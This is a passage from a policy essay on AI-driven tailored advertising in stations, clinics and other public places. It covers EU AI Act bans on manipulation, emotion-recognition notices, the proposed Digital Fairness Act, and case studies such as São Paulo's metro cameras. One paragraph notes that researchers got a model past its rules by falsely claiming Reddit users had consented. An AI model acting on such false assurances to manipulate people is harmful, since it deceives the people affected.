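A betting shop is the hardest of these cases. Customers can usually leave whenever they like, and they expect to see offers of bets inside. The greater danger is that someone who is trying to stop gambling will get a free-bet offer because a firm tagged his phone there three weeks earlier. The fact that he was there needs protection more than his state of mind while he was inside. Copley's campaign raised both problems because it showed women advertisements while they were waiting and used their visit to keep advertising to them for 30 days.

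Any list of sensitive places will be disputed. Jules Polonetsky, who runs the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MediaPost that sensitive locations are hard to identify. Lawmakers could make the list more manageable by following Washington's rule on messages and asking whether an advertisement concerns the reason people are there. That test would allow a lunch offer to everyone near a courthouse but not a loan offer to people attending eviction hearings.

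### Whether the same method can help patients

Healey herself said that geofencing "can have positive benefits for consumers". A charity could use it to tell people outside a methadone clinic about free counselling, and a hospital could use it to help patients find the right entrance. Gordon Feinblatt's *Geofencing Medical Data* suggests that physical therapists might want to reach people visiting orthopaedic clinics, though it recommends getting the visitors' consent first.

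In its letter *AB 1542* (2026), NAI, the trade association for advertising technology companies, asked Newsom to veto the bill. It cited a randomised trial with hundreds of thousands of users, in which tailored health advertisements significantly increased later searches for health information. It also cited large campaigns that had changed health beliefs and, in some contexts, led more people to try to give up nicotine.

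These trials are evidence that health advertising can do good, and they are better evidence than the sales figures that billboard companies publish. But NAI does not say that any of the trials chose people because they had visited a clinic, so they do not show how much good a ban on geofencing clinics would prevent. People in a clinic can also ask a nurse, who knows more about their condition than an advertiser does. The case for health advertising is strongest for people who have not yet sought care, and a geofence around a clinic is a poor way to find them.

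Bethany could reply that it was also offering useful information, and that a clinic that performs abortions would never hang its poster. A ban on geofencing therefore gives the clinic more influence over what patients see while they wait. But Bethany can still advertise to the general public, and women can look for its services online. It loses only the ability to target patients based on their clinic visit, and that restriction can be justified without judging whether its advice is good.

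NAI proposed that California require opt-in consent instead of a ban. That would be better than a right to opt out, but it would do little for patients if one more tap on "allow" counted as consent. The Kochava order's two conditions are a better model. McQueen had not asked for advertisements for juice cleanses, whereas a cancer patient who signs up for alerts about clinical trials near her hospital has both agreed to the use of her location and asked for the messages.

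## The European Union's ban on harmful AI manipulation

Unlike bans on geofencing clinics, the European Union's attempt to ban harmful AI manipulation is not limited to one kind of place. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, prohibits AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit certain vulnerabilities, in ways that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Both prohibitions apply whether or not the system uses personal data, so an operator cannot avoid them by showing that its camera stores nothing.

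The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* reports that authorities could not impose fines until that August. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities seem to have made little use of this power. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) records no formal enforcement over prohibited practices by about mid-2026, though a wiki is weak evidence and an authority may have acted since.

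### Technique, distortion, harm and cause

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, gives the fullest explanation of the bans, though it does not bind courts. The bans apply both to companies that supply AI systems and to those that use them, so a billboard owner is responsible for what it does with another firm's software. The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if an authority finds a prohibited technique, a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, with a plausible causal link between them.

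The technique can be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly to notice. A deceptive one presents false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. The European Commission includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so openness is not a complete defence. The early Calgary display that openly shouted at passers-by could therefore count.

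The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* confirms that the ban does not require intent to manipulate. It also notes that the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques to a draft that covered only subliminal ones. Software can learn such techniques from its training data, or because they raise the score it is trained to maximise. This matters for screens that keep showing whichever advertisement holds attention longest. However, a supplier that took proper precautions falls outside the ban if the manipulation is merely incidental.

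Distortion means that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It can be the system's objective or its effect. The European Commission requires enough evidence that the effect is likely, but not proof that anyone changed their mind. An authority would normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but it can consider the effect on a particular individual instead if the manipulation is highly personalised.

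In the Commission's view, making an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. Hardly any passers-by understand this about a screen that is secretly assessing them. But a breach also requires that the technique change what they decide. A regulator trying to prove this would lack experiments on contacts lasting a few seconds. The operator's sales records might be the best evidence available.

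The last requirement is a plausible link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. Companies are not responsible for outside causes that they could neither foresee nor control. The European Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in her life that the supplier knows nothing about. An operator whose software searches faces for distress would struggle to use this excuse, because it selected people for their distress even though it did not cause it.

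### Age, disability and hardship

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It still requires a material distortion of behaviour and likely significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or proof that the system appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already be less able to protect themselves.

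The European Commission reads the third category as covering people in vulnerable social or economic groups, such as those in extreme poverty. It can include temporary conditions such as unemployment or over-indebtedness, but it does not include loneliness or grievances, because anybody can experience them. As an example of a breach, the guidelines describe an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. This example is close to the loan screen.

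This list does not cover the frightened lawyer in the cancer clinic, but an authority could still protect her under Article 5(1)(a) if a system used a manipulative technique to exploit her fear. The authority would then have to prove the more demanding kind of distortion.

### Lawful persuasion

Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it. The European Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to weigh what they hear. Such persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason. The commuter's mortgage advertisement would very probably not breach the ban, because the Commission's guidelines allow lenders to take a client's age into account if the lenders follow financial and data protection law and the service benefits the people concerned.

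The Commission's examples of manipulation include a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. This almost exactly describes a screen fitted with a camera. By contrast, a system that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge and to help them counts as persuasion.

Consent can also affect whether a technique is lawful. A language course could use subliminal cues if its students knew about them and freely agreed. But the operator of a station screen has no practical way to get everyone's agreement. Telling people about the influence is easier, but the bookshop experiment suggests that this may not weaken it much, since "Sponsored" labels barely changed what people chose.

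### Notices about face analysis

Article 50(3) of the AI Act also requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system, or a system that categorises people by their biometric data, to inform everyone exposed to it, even if nobody is manipulated. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) confirms that this duty covers sorting by age or gender. The duty therefore applies to many of the advertising screens that vendors describe, provided that they use biometric data.

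People must receive the information by the time the system first analyses them. The Commission's example is a visible notice at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras assign visitors to age groups. The small print at Toronto's Union Station, which commuters could read only once they were on camera, would probably not meet this requirement. The guidelines mention train stations but do not explain how to inform people at one with a dozen entrances.

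The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Digital Omnibus, a law that postponed other parts of the AI Act in July, did not postpone this duty. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). Stricter duties for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition systems, begin on 2 December 2027, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports.

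The notice does not have to explain why the system is running. An operator could write "This screen estimates your mood" without adding that the screen offers loans to people who look upset. EU data protection law may require the operator to disclose the purpose, but only if the system processes personal data, which vendors tend to deny. The European Commission stresses that a notice does not make an unlawful system lawful.

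Shops may still read their customers' emotions. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical and safety reasons, but Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that this ban does not cover customers. New Zealand's code is stricter on this point because it restricts inferring emotions in the first place.

### Coffee for the tired, loans for the distressed

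Suppose a station has two new screens, neither marked by a sign. One scans passers-by for drooping eyelids and slow steps, and shows tired people an advertisement for a €3 coffee. The other scans for signs of distress and shows an offer of a free bet or a high-cost loan.

| Test | Coffee screen | Gambling or loan screen |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique | Doubtful | Probably met |
| Material distortion | Fails | Possibly met, but needs evidence |
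| Significant harm | Fails | Met if serious debt or a gambling relapse is likely |
| Causal link | No significant harm to link | Plausible, but hard to trace |
| Vulnerability listed in Article 5(1)(b) | Fails | Fails for distress alone, may be met for debt |

The coffee screen secretly uses the passer-by's tiredness, which she has not disclosed. But coffee is a sensible response to tiredness, and she knows what it costs and what it does. If the operator charged more when she looked exhausted, the technique would resemble the Commission's example of manipulation. Even then, she would lose well under a euro, which no authority is likely to call significant.

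The second screen is much more likely to use a prohibited technique. Distress may make a quick loan or a bet look better than it is, and the operator chooses that moment for that reason. Distortion is harder to prove. A passer-by must scan a code, apply and sign, and each step gives her time to reconsider. The operator could also point out that the lender had to check whether she could repay. The best answer to these objections would be records showing that distressed people took up the offer more often than others who saw the same advertisement.

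Whether the harm is significant depends heavily on the product. A loan that leaves someone unable to pay rent should qualify, as should an offer that draws a recovering gambler back into betting. A €2 scratch card usually would not, even if the screen used the same technique to sell it.

Article 5(1)(b) does not cover the screen's targeting of distress. Distress is not one of the vulnerabilities it lists, since someone may look upset because of a bereavement or a missed train. Debt can be one, so an operator that put the screen outside a debt advice office would be more likely to breach the ban. The European Commission accepts that targeting a characteristic, such as a postcode, that is closely correlated with a protected one can amount to exploitation.

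A regulator would therefore have a good case against the second screen if the product were dangerous and the operator's records showed that targeting distress worked. Without those records, the case would be hard to prove. The notice duty is easier to enforce because the screen recognises emotions and has no sign. The duty may not cover the coffee screen, because the AI Act's introductory text classes fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. It would apply only if sorting people into "tired" and "not tired" counts as biometric categorisation.

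### Harm as the standard

The harm-based account is designed to explain the difference between the scratch card and the ruinous loan. The test is whether the influence is likely to leave people worse off than they would otherwise have been, regardless of whether they agreed to it or noticed it.

"Otherwise" needs a definite comparison, and the fairest one is an ordinary poster for the same product. Suppose 500 people would have taken the loan after seeing the poster, and 550 take it when the screen uses its camera to choose when to show the advert. The tailoring is then responsible for 50 loans. The other 500 borrowers may have a serious complaint against the lender, but not about the tailoring.

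A defender of the account must also decide when a purchase harms someone who wanted it. Regret is one measure, but a gambler may not regret a bet until months later, and some people regret sensible purchases. The European Commission favours measurable loss, such as fees, debt or illness, when it looks for "objective and observable effects". This is easier to check, but it may count a small bet as a loss even for someone who enjoyed it and could afford it. Harm to other people also counts, such as harm to a borrower's children if the repayments come out of the food budget.

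The harm standard has advantages in a shared space, where nobody can practically give the consent that other standards might require. Regulators can permit the pharmacy's larger type and the coffee advertisement without a theory of what makes influence manipulative, and can focus on the products that do the most damage. But the standard also permits some hidden influence. In one of the European Commission's examples, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban because the long-term benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. Many people would still object to a machine influencing them this way without their knowledge, however good the results.

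Article 5 only partly follows this account, because it requires both damaged decision-making and significant harm. It does not cover a system that misleads people without harming them, or one that harms them by honest means. The Commission also wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. These limits are reasonable for a rule with penalties of €35 million, but they leave other laws to govern most of what a screen can do.

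### Fifty extra purchases a day

The hardest problem for the harm-based account is a small loss spread over many people. If 50,000 people pass a screen each day, and tailoring raises the share who make some harmful purchase by 0.1 percentage points, the screen causes 50 extra purchases a day. If each costs the buyer €20, buyers lose €1,000 a day, or €365,000 a year. No single buyer loses enough to complain about, but a hundred such screens would cost the public €36.5 million a year.

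The assumed effect is probably too large. In the Sydney counts, between about 2% and 20% of passers-by turned to look at a screen. If 5% look at this one, 2,500 people see it each day, and one in 50 of them would have to buy something they would not have bought after seeing the ordinary poster, which is a lot to expect from a glance. But even if the true effect were ten times smaller, the screen would still cause more than 1,800 harmful purchases a year.

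Almost no buyer could prove that she was harmed. Suppose that 1% of passers-by, or 500 a day, would buy the product without tailoring, and that 550 buy it with tailoring. Each of the 550 has only a one-in-eleven chance of having bought because of the tailoring, and an ordinary claim for damages would fail on those odds. The operator, however, could alternate tailored and untailored days and see the difference in total sales within a few weeks, if conditions were otherwise similar. The ban has an advantage over a lawsuit because an authority needs only a plausible link between the system and the harm, and does not have to identify the 50 extra buyers.

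It still has to show that the harm is significant, and the European Commission's guidance on this is mixed. The Commission says authorities should consider how many people a system affects, how vulnerable they are, how long the harm lasts and whether harms accumulate. Short-term, reversible effects may count for less unless they happen often. But the Commission also writes that individual effects should be "always material and significant in each case". Read literally, this means a large audience can strengthen a borderline case, but 18,250 trivial losses cannot add up to a significant harm.

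How strongly the ban applies therefore depends largely on who makes the purchases. If 500 regular commuters make all of them, each loses about €730 a year, a serious sum for someone on a low income. The AI Act's introductory text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, expressly includes harms "accumulated over time", which describes these losses well. If one purchase in a hundred sets off a gambling relapse, about 180 people a year suffer grave harm, which should count even though the average loss is low. The ban is weakest if 18,250 different people each lose €20 once.

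Losses can also build up across operators. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. Each bandit can say he did no villager noticeable harm, yet every villager loses his lunch. A commuter who passes twenty loan screens is in a similar position. In listing its factors, the European Commission cites two judgments about protected habitats, where authorities must assess a project together with others. Its reference to the cumulative effects of "multiple actions" could support assessing screens together too, but the Commission does not explain whether one operator must answer for the effects of its neighbours' screens.

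Some philosophers deny that small harms add up to a large one. T. M. Scanlon argued that we should rescue a man suffering painful electric shocks even if this interrupts a football match for millions of viewers, because no number of minor disappointments outweighs his pain. His argument is a good reason not to sacrifice one person to save many people €20 each. But it does little to defend the operator, who without tailoring would lose only the extra profit and could still show an ordinary poster. The screen can therefore be wrong on the harm-based account because of the combined losses, even though Article 5 might not prohibit it.

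### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Existing EU consumer law is better suited to small losses than the ban, because it does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the general law against misleading and aggressive selling, requires only that a practice is likely to distort an average consumer's economic decisions. It might therefore cover the sale of the scratch card to someone in distress.

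On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the directive and apply directly in every member state. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the title is misleading, because the proposal also covers selling offline. A station screen could therefore fall under its general rules. The proposal's new ban on manipulative design applies to an "online interface", and it is less certain that a station screen would count as one.

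The proposal would improve the treatment of vulnerability. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the new test would include any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. This would fit a bereaved commuter or a frightened patient much better than the AI Act's three categories do. The proposal also bans advertising based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor. If the Czech tobacconists' face analysis counts as profiling, this could stop their screens from choosing LEGO advertisements for a six-year-old. It would protect a sixteen-year-old less, because the software might take them for an adult.

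The Commission left out a rule that would have directly covered the loan screen. Its 2025 consultation had named advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states", according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The impact assessment's preferred option included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising contains no such ban, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Authorities would have to rely on the general rules.

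The same impact assessment adds up small losses. It estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of wasted time, as *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports. That is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains that the proposal still leaves users to do too much to protect themselves. Passers-by are in an even worse position. The proposal is not yet law, and would apply only a year after its adoption and entry into force.

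### Developers' rules for people who are not users

AI developers' own rules give passers-by some protection, but most of it depends on the developer's customer. The European Commission expects developers to build in reasonable safeguards against manipulation that harms "users or other persons", to forbid prohibited uses in their terms, and to act when they learn of misuse. Some developers also address third parties in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to consider the interests of people who are not giving them instructions, and not to influence anyone by exploiting psychological weaknesses. A model can apply such a rule only to the information it receives. If a customer asks for twenty cheerful headlines about loans and uses separate software to pick out distressed faces, the request gives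 the model no grounds to refuse. The customer can also lie, as the Zurich researchers did when they told a model that the Reddit users had consented. And a passer-by can hardly report a breach of the developer's terms, because the screen does not show which model wrote the advertisement.

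## Consent, autonomy and harm compared across the cases

Canadian regulators judged mall cameras mainly by whether shoppers had agreed to them, while the EU's ban on manipulation requires both impaired decisions and significant harm. A case from São Paulo, Brazil, raises questions about consent, autonomy and harm. ViaQuatro, which runs Line 4 of the city's metro, put "digital doors" with advertising screens and cameras in seven stations. According to Access Now, a digital-rights group, their software predicted the emotion, sex and age of passengers who looked at the advertisements. The consumer institute Idec sued in 2018, and one of its lawyers later called the system "forced market research".

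ViaQuatro argued that the software only detected faces and produced statistics, according to the 37th Civil Court of São Paulo's summary (2021). Early in the case, the court gave the company 48 hours to switch the cameras off, and then told it to cover them with stickers. When ViaQuatro wanted to turn the advertisements back on, the court confirmed that nothing prevented this, because its order covered only the collection of information about passengers.

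ViaQuatro lost in 2021 and again on appeal. Idec's *ViaQuatro is fined in R$ 500,000* (2023) reports that the appeal court raised the damages from R$100,000 to R$500,000, payable to a public fund, though the company could still appeal. Idec had asked for at least R$100 million. Access Now estimated that the first ruling would protect about 350,000 passers-by, so the award comes to about R$1.43 per person. Three people also sued the company separately and lost.

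Here are eleven cases, with the verdict that each account supports on the evidence so far:

| Case | What the system sensed | How it tailored the message | Could people avoid it? | Consent | Autonomy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streetcar radio, Washington | Nothing | Not at all | Only by getting off | No agreement, but no tailoring | Open, but takes attention | Slight |
| Mall directories, Canada | Faces, age, sex | No tailoring found | Yes, if they knew | Wrong | No message to judge | None shown |
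| Snack machines, Waterloo | Faces, age, sex | No tailoring found | Yes, if they knew | Wrong | No message to judge | None shown |
| Union Station screens, Toronto | Faces, age, sex | Disputed | Hardly | Wrong | Depends on the advertisement | None shown |
| Metro doors, São Paulo | Faces, age, sex, emotion | Perhaps in later advertisements | Hardly | Wrong | Wrong if emotion guided the selling | Collective damages only |
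| Samsung campaign, Westfield malls | Faces, age, sex | Slogan by age and sex | The slogan, by looking away | Wrong | Acceptable | None likely |
| Traficon tobacconists, Czech Republic | Faces, age, sex | Hid tobacco from minors, chose other advertisements | By shopping elsewhere | Wrong | Acceptable for adults, wrong for children | Some benefit, some risk |
| Copley's clinic advertisements | Phone location | Pregnancy messages for up to 30 days | Hardly | Wrong | Wrong, because they hid the sender's aim | Possible, never measured |
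| Early Calgary display | Distance, attention | Grew more insistent when ignored | Only by leaving | Wrong | Wrong, because of the pressure | Trivial |
| Bedding-store robot, Japan | Speech | Replied to what people said | By walking past | Acceptable once someone answers | Acceptable for adults, doubtful for children | None shown |
| Reddit experiment | Posts and past comments | Arguments, some from invented people | Yes, but they thought a person was writing | Wrong | Wrong | Small for members, perhaps larger for the forum |

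Nine of the eleven cases fail on consent. The exceptions are the streetcar radio, which tailored nothing, and the robot, which greeted everybody alike and adapted only to people who answered. These verdicts would give a regulator with few staff little help in setting priorities, because a map that counted shoppers fails just as a campaign aimed at women in clinics does. Supporters of the consent-based account could rank the failures by how sensitive the information was, but they would need a reason for calling some information more sensitive. The obvious reasons concern what somebody could do with it, so the ranking would depend on harm and autonomy too.

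The conclusions about harm are nearly the reverse. No court or investigator in these cases established that a particular person had lost money or fallen ill, partly because nobody measured such harm and partly because most of the effects were probably small.

The accounts differ most clearly on the Samsung campaign. Shoppers had not agreed to it, but they could judge the slogans for themselves and probably lost nothing. In the clinic and Reddit cases, the senders hid something their readers would have wanted to know, so consent and autonomy support the same verdict.

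In most of the cases, people also had little chance of finding out what the system was doing. The Peak, a Canadian newsletter, reports that the Union Station screens had been in place for about three years when a Reddit user drew attention to them. Most of the operators also had an easy alternative. ViaQuatro's screens, for example, could still show advertisements when stickers covered the cameras.

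### One credit card on five screens

Suppose a bank uses a station screen to advertise a credit card at 25% interest. The rate appears in large type and is the same for everyone, so only the tailoring changes.

| What the screen responds to | Consent | Autonomy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather | Acceptable, because it uses nothing about the viewer | Acceptable if the headline is fair | Acceptable, because it differs little from a poster |
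| Estimated age and sex | Wrong, because nobody agreed to the assessment | Acceptable for adults, who can read the rate and decide | Acceptable unless it draws in people likely to fall into debt |
| Estimated mood | Wrong, for the same reason | Wrong if it uses low spirits to sell | Wrong if sad people borrow more and cannot repay |
| A profile linked to a phone | Wrong, because permission given to an app does not cover this | Depends on the profile: "film fan" is harmless, "behind on rent" is not | Risky, because it can pick out people in debt |
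| A viewer's replies to a talking agent | Acceptable if she starts the conversation knowing what it is, wrong if it accosts her | Acceptable if it gives true reasons, wrong if it invents them or wears her down | Small on average, possibly serious for the few who stop |

The weather screen can take advantage of people's low moods without a camera or any personal data. Suppose the bank's software detects that applications rise on dark, wet Monday evenings and starts showing "You deserve a treat" at those times. On the consent-based account, the verdict doesn't change, because the screen still uses no information about the viewer. On the autonomy-based account, the screen now resembles the mood screen, although it is cruder because it cannot detect who is actually unhappy.

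Age and sex can matter more than the table suggests if the bank also has a cheaper card. If it showed that card only to men, some women would pay more without knowing they had missed a better offer. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, warns in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that companies can use profiles to exclude people from offers as well as to target them. People outside the target group can therefore be harmed, and they are even less likely to complain than those inside it.

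A screen that reads moods will sometimes misread them. If it classifies a tired commuter as miserable, it has probably done her no harm, but the bank has still tried to profit from misery. On the autonomy-based account, that attempt can be wrong even when it fails.

Using the phone profile to choose adverts for a public screen can reveal private information to bystanders, a problem that would not arise if the adverts appeared on the phone itself. Suppose a commuter walks up with two colleagues, and the screen changes to "Behind on the rent? Spread the cost." Her colleagues may guess that the advert was chosen because she is short of money. BEUC mentions commercial profiles with labels such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior", which people would not want revealed on a public screen. Even an operator with a valid agreement from the phone's owner would have to avoid revealing such things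 to the people beside her.

The verdict on the talking agent could vary more than in any other case. The agent could explain what 25% interest means for someone who pays off half her balance each month, which no poster can do. It could also overcome every doubt she raises with claims she cannot check. The evidence that AI persuades better than people comes from long written conversations. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), which tested a talking robot run by a language model, calls the role of such robots in persuasion "largely unexplored". The verdict therefore has to depend on what the agent is built to do and on records of what it said.

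An agent that a commuter has chosen to approach may treat her better than the mood screen does, even if it learns far more about her. She knows that she is giving it information, and she can ask it about the interest rate.

### Each account at its weakest

A strict consent rule would stop a pharmacy screen from enlarging its type for an older customer until she pressed a consent button, which she might not be able to read. Supporters of the rule could make an exception for help, but they would then be judging the influence by its effect on her rather than by her consent. The rule would also allow the bank to sell on gloomy evenings.

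Consent also depends on a theory of manipulation, so it cannot replace one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that manipulation is commonly thought to invalidate consent, a view many medical ethicists share. If a screen persuades a commuter to press "yes", a regulator has to know whether the persuasion was manipulative before deciding whether her consent is valid.

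The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some right other than a right not to be manipulated. If commuters have a right not to have their faces assessed, the mood screen is wrong for that reason, and nobody needs to define manipulation. But the gloomy-evening screen infringes no such right. Gibert's supporters would have to accept that screen or name another right it infringes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would need an independent reason to think the right exists.

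Measurement is the main difficulty for the autonomy-based account. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Even for ordinary advertising, the verdict depends heavily on the test. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared consumers to a man attacked by demons that gave him a passion for silk shirts, then kitchenware, then orange squash. Michael Phillips later collected a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power. If Phillips is right, nearly every poster would pass a test that looks for damaged decisions, but most would still fail a test like Klenk's, which looks for methods indifferent to people's reasons.

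The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that the target usually still makes her own choice, and that people who value their autonomy accept some manipulation, for example in courtship. Her example is a good reason not to treat every artful influence as a harm, but it doesn't apply easily to advertising in a station. People who are courting can expect some artfulness and respond in kind, whereas a commuter has no such understanding with a bank that advertises on a screen there.

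The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify influencing people deliberately. An operator might also argue that a screen has to show something, and that whatever it shows will influence somebody. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, make a similar argument about cafeterias, which have to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a passenger on a packed subway train, who can't help bumping into people but still isn't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. The example doesn't settle which deliberate influences are as bad as a shove.

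Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, thinks the law needs only an approximate definition of manipulation, one that identifies the forms most in need of regulation. This is reasonable for a rule requiring operators to switch off mood detection, but less reassuring for a company facing a fine of millions of euros over a borderline headline.

Under the harm standard, proof of harm usually comes late. Someone who takes the bank's card today may not miss a payment until next year, when the campaign will have ended and the software may have changed. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that manipulation becomes a legal wrong only when someone proves a harm beyond a social or institutional one. A regulator could act on likely harm instead, but would have little evidence about such brief encounters.

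This account has even more trouble with an imposition that does no harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, because people can still object to a trick that benefits them. A supporter could reply that losing control over a decision is itself a harm. Many ethicists consider manipulation intrinsically harmful for a similar reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But a regulator would then again have to measure people's control over their decisions, so the account would lose most of its practical advantage.

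### Duties that rise as escape gets harder

A rule can draw on more than one standard. Regulators could, for example, impose stricter duties on operators whose screens are harder to avoid. When people can't easily leave, any implied consent is weaker and the operator can take more of their attention.

Some evidence suggests that people who cannot get away are also easier to sell to. In *Mobile Ad Effectiveness*, Andrews, Luo and colleagues (2016) studied 14,972 phone users on subway trains, to whom a telecom company sent offers at random. About 2.1% bought something when there were fewer than two people per square metre, and 4.3% when there were five. The researchers could not assign passengers to crowded trains, but the difference also held when unexpected delays changed how full the trains were. They suggest that people on crowded trains turn to their phones, and that advertisements can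 be a welcome relief.

On the harm-based account, there may be nothing wrong with selling to passengers on a crowded train, since the buyers may have been glad of the distraction. On the autonomy-based account, much depends on the product. A cheap film offer during a delay seems fair, but a lender that sent more offers whenever a train got stuck would be using the passengers' discomfort against them. The result may not apply to screens on walls, which offer no private escape from a crowd. INFORMS's *In a maddening subway crowd?* also warns that people in a crowded restaurant or stadium may respond differently.

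The operator of a screen on a wide shopping street might be allowed to choose advertisements by age group if it put up a clear notice at a distance. An operator on a station platform could choose them using only the time, the weather and the train timetable. The same limit would apply in a lift, a hospital waiting room or the entrance hall of an apartment block, where the advertisements would also have to be silent and still. Apartment blocks belong in this group because residents pass the same screen every day.

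Some people can avoid a screen more easily than others. A wheelchair user may depend on the one lift with a screen in it, while other passengers can take the stairs. The standard should be based on the people with the fewest alternatives, or it will mainly protect those who need it least. Inspectors could apply it without knowing anything about individual passengers, by checking whether a station has another lift.

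Regulators can leave more of the choice to users online than in public places. Domínguez de Olazábal complains that the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act deals with addictive features largely by requiring an off switch. The European Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt businesses. A station screen has no individual settings, so an untailored default matters much more there than on a phone.

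### Moods, places, permits and proof

A scale based on avoidability would still let operators use a screen on a wide street to look for unhappy people, so it also needs a ban in all locations on tailoring to mood or vulnerability. BEUC wants the EU to prohibit any personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, proposes treating such exploitation as a breach of professional diligence, the standard of care that EU consumer law expects of traders.

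The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a data policy think tank, objects that rules based on categories such as age or health would overlap with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. This objection is reasonable for websites but weaker for screens in stations, because the Digital Services Act's limits on targeted advertising apply to online platforms, and screen operators usually say that they process no personal data.

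A badly drafted ban could encourage operators to look harder for vulnerable people in order to exclude them. The proposed Digital Fairness Act avoids this by not requiring traders to process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. But its ban on harmful personalised pricing applies only when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. A trader could escape such a test by keeping its estimates vague. Banning the inference itself avoids both problems, because an operator that may not estimate mood has no reason to look for it and cannot escape the ban by keeping its estimates vague.

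Only a rule about the place can keep an untailored loan poster out of a hospital waiting room, so protected places are a necessary addition. But no list of places can cover a commuter who gets bad news by phone on an ordinary street, and the ban on reading moods has to protect her.

When individuals can't decide for themselves, a public authority could decide for them by requiring a permit. The French system requires one before anyone installs an audience-measuring device. In São Paulo, ViaQuatro defended its screens partly by arguing that the authority behind its metro concession had authorised the advertising that earned the company revenue. But an authority can approve an advertising screen without giving much thought to the camera inside it, and an authority that shares the income has a reason not to ask about the camera. The permit should therefore come from a body with no share in the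 revenue. It should specify what the system may infer and how it may use those inferences, and it should expire so that the operator has to explain any change in the software.

Idec also asked the São Paulo court to reverse the burden of proof. There is a strong case for this because the operator controls the software and its records, while a passer-by usually doesn't know there is anything to prove. But no operator can prove that its screen has never manipulated anybody. It could reasonably be required to show what the software infers about people and which result the software learns to maximise. An operator that wants to tailor by age could also be required to compare total sales on tailored and untailored days. Following individual buyers to see who fell into debt would give better evidence, but it would require much more surveillance than the screen does.

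A corner shop could not afford these duties as easily as a metro company. Exempting screens that use no information about passers-by would spare most small businesses. Some of the others would decide that tailoring was not worth the paperwork and go back to showing everybody the same advertisement. Since nobody has shown how much tailoring adds to an ordinary poster, the public would probably lose little.

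Any detailed rule will also go out of date. Sibony and colleagues point out that the Digital Fairness Act would let the European Commission add new digital tricks to its blacklist quickly, but not offline ones. If a court decided that a station screen was not an online interface, banning a trick invented for it might require new legislation. They recommend giving the Commission power to update the whole list, which would avoid disputes over whether a screen counts as online.

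### Free speech

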